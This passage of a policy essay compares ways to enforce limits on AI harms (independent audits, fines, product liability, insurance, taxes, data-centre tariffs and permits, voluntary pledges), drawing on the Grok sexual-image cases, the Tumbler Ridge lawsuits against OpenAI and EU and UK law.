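An auditor that the provider hires and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. X is the clearest example. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, among other things, that X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. Albert describes how X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed industry guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds.

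Paid auditors have a financial incentive to avoid negative reports. If an audit is worth $2 million a year and the firm expects to keep the client for five years, a negative report in the first year puts $8 million of future fees at risk. The incentive remains even though, as defenders of the system can point out, FTI was also a paid auditor and was critical anyway. Accounting firms also have reputations to protect, and a firm that knows a complicated product may find more than a newcomer would. X was free to change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so from time to time.

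Solarova and colleagues mention rotation, publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. Rotation alone would not have stopped X, which wanted a new auditor. A better arrangement is for providers to pay into a fund and for the regulator to choose the auditor for a fixed term, such as three years. The provider still bears the cost, but the auditor loses nothing by writing a harsh report. The regulator may appoint a weak firm or come under pressure from politicians, so vetted researchers should have access to the same data and be free to publish different findings.

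Food safety regulation goes further. Belli notes that EU law, rather than the company, defines safe food, and that national authorities take their own samples. He contrasts this with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which rely mainly on companies' own assessments. The comparison works well for false answers, which inspectors could sample much as they sample food, but less well for a provider's total energy use, which they cannot sample from outside.

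### Trade secrets and private conversations

Providers object that an audit would expose valuable information. A rival who knew how much energy each task takes could estimate a provider's costs and undercut its prices, and attackers could learn how the safeguards work from the logs of blocked requests. These are reasonable grounds for limiting publication, but they don't justify denying the auditor access. Under the DSA, a company can already remove sensitive information from the published version of its audit, but as Holznagel points out, the auditor must still cover the subject. The Act's rules on researchers' access also protect trade secrets.

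For energy, a provider could give the auditor monthly meter readings for each site and publish only the yearly total and the average for each type of task. The total would reveal little about any single product. A provider also has a weaker case for secrecy when a competitor has already published similar information, as Google did for the energy use of its median prompt.

When a provider keeps information secret, outsiders can't repeat the calculation and have to trust the result, even if the auditor sees everything. The less a provider publishes, the more important it is that somebody else chooses the auditor.

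Users' privacy is a more serious obstacle than trade secrets. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they haven't agreed to let an auditor read those conversations. The auditor could run a program on the provider's own computers to pick out answers about the news, remove names and other personal details, and pass only those answers to human checkers. But removing every name would also hide false accusations against private individuals, which are among the worst errors a chatbot makes. To test for these errors, the auditor could ask the chatbot about volunteers who have agreed to let checkers compare its answers with the facts of their lives.

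## How targets are enforced and who pays

An audit that finds a breach changes little unless the breach has consequences for the provider. A government can fine the provider, let victims sue it, tax the harmful activity or refuse a permit. Each works under different conditions. The money also goes to different people, so a penalty can deter a provider without helping anyone it harmed.

| Instrument | What it needs to work | Where the money goes |
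|---|---|---|
| Fine | A clear limit and a good chance of catching breaches | The treasury |
| Liability | A victim who can identify the product and prove a loss | The victim |
| Insurance | Liability, and enough past claims to set a premium | The victim, through the insurer |
| Tax | A measurable activity that rises and falls with the harm | The treasury, or a fund for those harmed |
| Tariff | A utility that knows what each customer's equipment costs | The utility, which then charges others less |
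| Permit | A project that can't start without permission | Precautions at the site |
| Voluntary pledge | A company with its own reasons to keep its word | Nobody outside the company |

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a provider gains $50 million by breaking a limit, perhaps by leaving out an expensive safeguard, and the regulator catches one breach in ten. If the fine is F, the provider expects to pay F ÷ 10. Breaking the limit stops being profitable only when

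F ÷ 10 > $50 million, so F > $500 million.

A regulator that caught half of all breaches would need a fine of just over $100 million, so better audits allow smaller fines. Delayed payment requires larger ones. If the provider pays three years after the breach and earns 10 per cent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to exceed $500 million × 1.1³ ≈ $666 million.

A fine of this size makes the breach unprofitable however useful the product is, which is right for a prohibited harm. If the regulator only wants to reduce a harm, the expected fine should equal the damage. In the earlier news assistant example, each percentage point of false answers did $4.8 million of harm a year. If the regulator catches half of all breaches, a fine of $9.6 million for each point above the limit makes the provider pay for that harm on average.

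### Ceilings in European and British law

Legislators cap fines, usually at a share of the company's worldwide turnover. The AI Act's figures come from Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), and those for Britain, where Ofcom regulates online services, come from Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The last column shows the turnover at which the percentage allows a fine of 500 million in the law's own currency.

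| Law | Ceiling | Turnover needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €8.3 billion |
| AI Act, banned sexual images | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | €7.1 billion |
| AI Act, failure to mark AI output | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €16.7 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% or £18 million, whichever is higher | £5 billion |

A provider with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of at most €120 million under the Digital Services Act. If the European Commission catches one breach in ten, the fine deters only breaches that would gain the provider up to €12 million. To deter a breach that would gain it €50 million, the Commission would have to catch about 42 per cent of breaches.

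Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower, rather than the higher, of a fixed amount and a percentage of annual turnover. A website that digitally undresses people in photographs and takes in €2 million a year would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, or 7% of its turnover.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until the same date in December to start marking output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December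 2027 at the earliest. Since 2 August 2026, the original Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million.

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act sets a limit on lost work, electricity use or the time people spend checking false answers, so a fine for missing a target on those harms would need a new law.

### Sexual images made with Grok

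The most useful test of these powers so far concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports that xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. Users soon found that Grok would undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that it produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which are clearly illegal.

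| Date | Step | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | X limits the feature on its network to paying users | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X | 14 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X | 28 |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans the practice | 87 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case without a finding | 289 |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on such systems takes effect | 338 |

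The Amsterdam court acted much faster than the regulators. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, explains that Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought the regulators were too slow. The judge could order the companies to stop without first deciding whether X had assessed its risks properly. Ofcom has to gather evidence, publish provisional findings and let the company respond before it decides. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December.

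The Dutch order carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. PPC Land reports that this cap applies separately to each of three companies. Each would reach it after 100 days of disobedience and owe nothing more for further days. The stronger sanction is probably the order not to offer Grok on X while the breach continues, which Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) also describes. The Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

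The effect of all this on the images is harder to judge. X restricted the feature before either regulator had opened a case, although people could reportedly still use similar tools on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found in June that Grok was still hosting such images. Bad publicity and the threat of penalties probably reduced the harm but didn't end it, and nobody can separate their effects.

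Investigations can also change conduct without a fine. Ofcom found a fault, largely unrelated to Grok, that sometimes let accounts without a verified age reach pornography on X. X fixed it immediately.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Her criticism of enforcement is fair, but the new ban makes a regulator's task easier. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, notes that the ban also covers AI systems that lack adequate technical safeguards against such images. Testing whether a system makes the images is simpler than proving that a company assessed a broad risk badly.

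Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge the law, but it will be harder to enforce the ban against many of these sites than against X, which has offices, advertisers and a large European audience to lose.

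A large company can delay the consequences. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate case about its blue checkmarks, after a two-year investigation. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X challenged the fine in court and that the US Justice Department applied to support X in September 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission had approved X's plan for complying with the rules, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. A fine may therefore lead to changes while the company is still contesting it.

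### Liability for identifiable victims

A victim who sues has a strong motive to find evidence and doesn't have to wait for a regulator. But she must know who harmed her, and her loss must be large enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

The cases over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, meet these conditions unusually well. In February 2026, an 18-year-old who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT killed eight people. CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court for failing to warn the police, including one from the province. OpenAI had flagged her account months earlier and banned it. The plaintiffs allege that some staff wanted to alert the Canadian police but company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says her activity didn't meet its threshold for referral to the police at the time.

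The victims and the product the killer used are known, but the plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police and that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. Litigation has already given British Columbia the chat logs, though, which it did not get through voluntary cooperation.

American states can also sue, which helps when individual victims can't afford to. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to young users and its claims about ChatGPT's safety. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over the Grok images. They relied on consumer protection law, according to *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026). That law is an awkward fit for third parties, because the states say the company misled consumers about safety, but a girl whose classmate used Grok to undress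 her in a photograph may never have used it herself or read the company's promises. Victims can bring their own claims, as three teenagers in Tennessee have done, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Liability works badly for the news assistant. The assistant takes half an hour from each of 2.4 million outsiders, and that time is worth $10 per person, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action could combine the claims into one worth $24 million, but the members would still have to show which product generated the false story they checked. If three equally popular and equally unreliable assistants could have generated it, the chance that any particular one did is one in three, and a civil court usually requires more than one in two.

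Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims by women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Decades later, the women couldn't identify who had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share. But the pills were practically identical, while chatbots differ in how often they invent things, so charging by market share would make careful providers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

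The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue an importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

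The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. It might therefore help someone who falls ill because of a defective health product, but not a translator who loses clients or an editor who loses working time. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so companies will probably argue that the directive doesn't cover false answers.

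### Insurance

Insurance can turn a rare lawsuit into a regular cost. Suppose a provider has a 1 in 100 chance each year of having to pay $500 million in damages. An insurer would charge at least $5 million a year. If a safeguard halves the chance and the insurer can verify that it works, the premium falls by $2.5 million, so the provider gains if the safeguard costs less than that per year. Compulsory insurance also helps with companies that couldn't pay the damages. A start-up with $10 million in assets has little reason to worry about the other $490 million of a $500 million judgment unless it has to insure against it.

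Insurers pay only when the provider is liable, so insurance doesn't help victims whom liability rules leave out. Insurers also need past claims to estimate risk, and generative AI has a short history. Many customers may depend on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires in different towns are mostly independent. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for injuries and fraud than for damage to the public record.

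### What a tax can do

A tax doesn't require anyone to identify a victim or prove a breach. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for taxing AI: to discourage a harmful activity, to move money to the people who bear its costs, and to pay for oversight.

The opening example shows how the first two can work together. Each unit costs outsiders 20. A tax of 20 per unit reduces use to the best quantity of 60 units and raises 60 × 20 = 1,200, which equals the harm that remains. The government could use this revenue to compensate the outsiders in full if it could find them. But Faivre and Cen warn that tax revenue may go to unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for a particular purpose.

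The right tax depends on its purpose. A tax meant to reduce harm should fall on something that rises and falls with the harm and that the provider can change. A tax meant to share AI's gains is better based on profits. A fee on the industry can fund oversight, as fees on tobacco companies fund tobacco regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. Congress gave at least $55 million for 2026 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI research programmes, a small sum for an industry this large.

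| Tax on | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI services that customers buy | Everyday use | Training, and companies' use of their own models |
| Rented computing | Training and use | Providers that own their data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Training and use, whoever owns the building | Harm from the content of the answers |
| Profits above a normal level | The largest winners | Any reduction in harm, since the tax stays the same |

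The existing tax system may encourage employers to replace workers with AI. An American employer who pays a worker $60,000 also owes 7.65 per cent in payroll tax, or $4,590, for a total of $64,590. An AI system that does the same work for $62,000 saves the employer $2,590, even though it costs $2,000 more than the worker's wages. Taxing the AI service at the same rate would raise its cost to about $66,700 and remove this advantage. But the tax would also apply to AI that helps workers do their jobs, and the revenue would help displaced workers only if the government spent it on them.

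### Objections to taxing AI

A company can pass a tax on to its users by raising prices. In the opening example, competition holds the price at cost, so users pay the whole tax. Faivre and Cen reply that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, which discourages harmful use. This is a good answer if the aim is to reduce harm, but a weak one if the aim is to make AI companies share their profits, because a student with a cheap subscription could end up paying a tax meant for the companies' shareholders.

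Companies can also move their computing to avoid a tax, just as they can to meet a carbon target. A tax on AI services where people use them is harder to avoid, because customers move less easily than computing does, but it does not cover model training.

Harm is hard to measure even where use is metered. Using a cubic metre of water may cost outsiders $5 in a dry valley and 50 cents beside a large river, so a uniform tax of $2 would be too low in the valley and too high by the river. No meter exists for misinformation, and a tax on the number of answers would tax accurate answers as much as false ones.

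Critics also fear that a tax would slow innovation and productivity. It would probably reduce some investment, but in the opening example it eliminates only the uses worth less than their full cost to society. The objection is strongest when the tax exceeds the damage, or when the calculation leaves out AI's benefits to outsiders, such as a medical discovery that other researchers can use. A government that is unsure of the damage can start with a low rate. It should also expect the companies to lobby for exemptions, since they have more money and expertise than the people who would benefit from the tax.

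Some harms are unsuitable for a tax even if they can be measured accurately. Faivre and Cen think this is true of privacy violations and discrimination because a price suggests that a certain amount of violation is acceptable. Suppose a lender makes $300 more on each application by using a model that wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group, and the tax is $200 per rejected applicant. The lender would keep the model and pay the tax without breaking the law. They add that any feasible payment may fall far short of the victim's loss. A fine for violating a prohibition could cost the lender as much as the tax, but a court could also order the lender to stop.

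### Tariffs and permits for data centres

Taxes and charges are most promising for local costs, because utilities already measure what each large customer uses. In 2026, Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in America, according to Faivre and Cen. Such a tax gives operators a reason to save power, but it doesn't charge them for equipment that a utility builds for them and they never use, because unused capacity consumes no electricity.

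Ohio's tariff addresses this second problem. Large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If a utility spends $400 million a year to supply a data centre that uses only half its contracted capacity, charging the data centre only for what it uses would leave other customers to cover $200 million. Under the 85 per cent rule, the data centre pays $340 million and other customers cover $60 million. The rule also discourages companies from reserving power for projects they may never build. But power lines can last for 40 years or more, so households may still have to pay for lines built for a data centre that closes after its obligation ends.

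A local authority can set permit conditions before any harm occurs. It could require a year of readings from nearby wells, limit water use in dry months, and cap the running hours of gas turbines. The threat of refusal is powerful because delay is expensive. If a $20 billion data centre sits idle and its owners pay 10 per cent a year for their capital, they lose about $5.5 million a day, far more than the Dutch court's daily penalty.

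Permits work only if the authority is willing to stop a project that goes ahead without one. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups allege in a lawsuit that xAI is illegally running dozens of gas turbines without a permit to power a data centre in Mississippi, near homes, schools and churches. Cook and Chan report that the US Justice Department filed a motion in July 2026 to intervene in the company's defence. Permits are also much less useful for models, because in most countries a provider can release a model without anyone's approval.

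### Voluntary pledges

Companies can make promises faster than governments can pass laws. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI changed its criteria for reporting users to the police, and says it would now report activity like the shooter's. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Caio Machado, a Harvard researcher whom CIVICUS interviewed, points out that this figure doesn't show how many threats OpenAI missed or how many users it wrongly reported. OpenAI can also change its criteria again, and its promise doesn't bind competitors.

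A pledge is more useful when a regulator can check it. For example, a provider could promise to keep false answers about news below 3 per cent, let an outside auditor publish the result, and write the promise into its contracts with customers. Customers would then have a legal claim if the provider broke the promise, but the outsiders who bear the harm still would not.

### What escapes every instrument

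Openly released models are hard to bring under any of these rules. The EU's product liability rules, for example, exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This is reasonable, because a volunteer who shares code can't insure against everything strangers do with it. The law can still cover a company that charges for a service built on such a model, but it can do little about someone who runs one on their own computer, except punish them for what they make.

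A foreign provider with no assets in the country may ignore a fine, in which case the regulator has to work through companies it can reach. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. In the most serious British cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies to withdraw their services or internet providers to block a site. A blocked site can return under another name, but losing its payment services may harm it more than an unpaid fine.

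Legal definitions leave other gaps. In February 2026, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the Grok investigation, so its case concerns X (Digital Policy Alert). Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the British law excludes a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The Dutch court's ruling reaches further because it protects people living in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok therefore can't offer the feature anywhere, since it doesn't check where the person in the photograph lives.

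Harms with many sources need a different solution. When a magazine receives a thousand worthless stories, the editor can't prove which chatbot wrote them, and no single story does enough damage to justify a claim. A government could charge all large providers a levy and use it to pay for screening. But a levy based only on market share gives each provider little reason to improve. Suppose the levy covers $24 million of damage, and a provider with a fifth of the market causes a fifth of it. If that provider halves the damage it causes, it prevents $2.4 million of harm but saves only $480,000, while its rivals save the rest. A levy based on audited error rates as well as market share would reward the improvement properly.

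### Prospects for federal law in the United States

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This improves the chances of a federal law, but most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His Justice Department has intervened twice in three months on the side of Musk's companies, which suggests strict penalties would meet resistance.

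Taxes are easier to get through Congress. Faivre and Cen explain that the Senate can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. But the president can veto a tax too, and reconciliation is meant for measures that affect the budget. An excise tax on data centres' electricity would probably qualify, but a limit on false answers would not.

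Reporting requirements with bipartisan support, such as those in Senators Hawley and Warner's bill on AI-related layoffs, seem more likely to become law in the next two years than limits with large penalties. Until Congress acts, enforcement in the United States will depend mostly on state governments, utility regulators and the courts.
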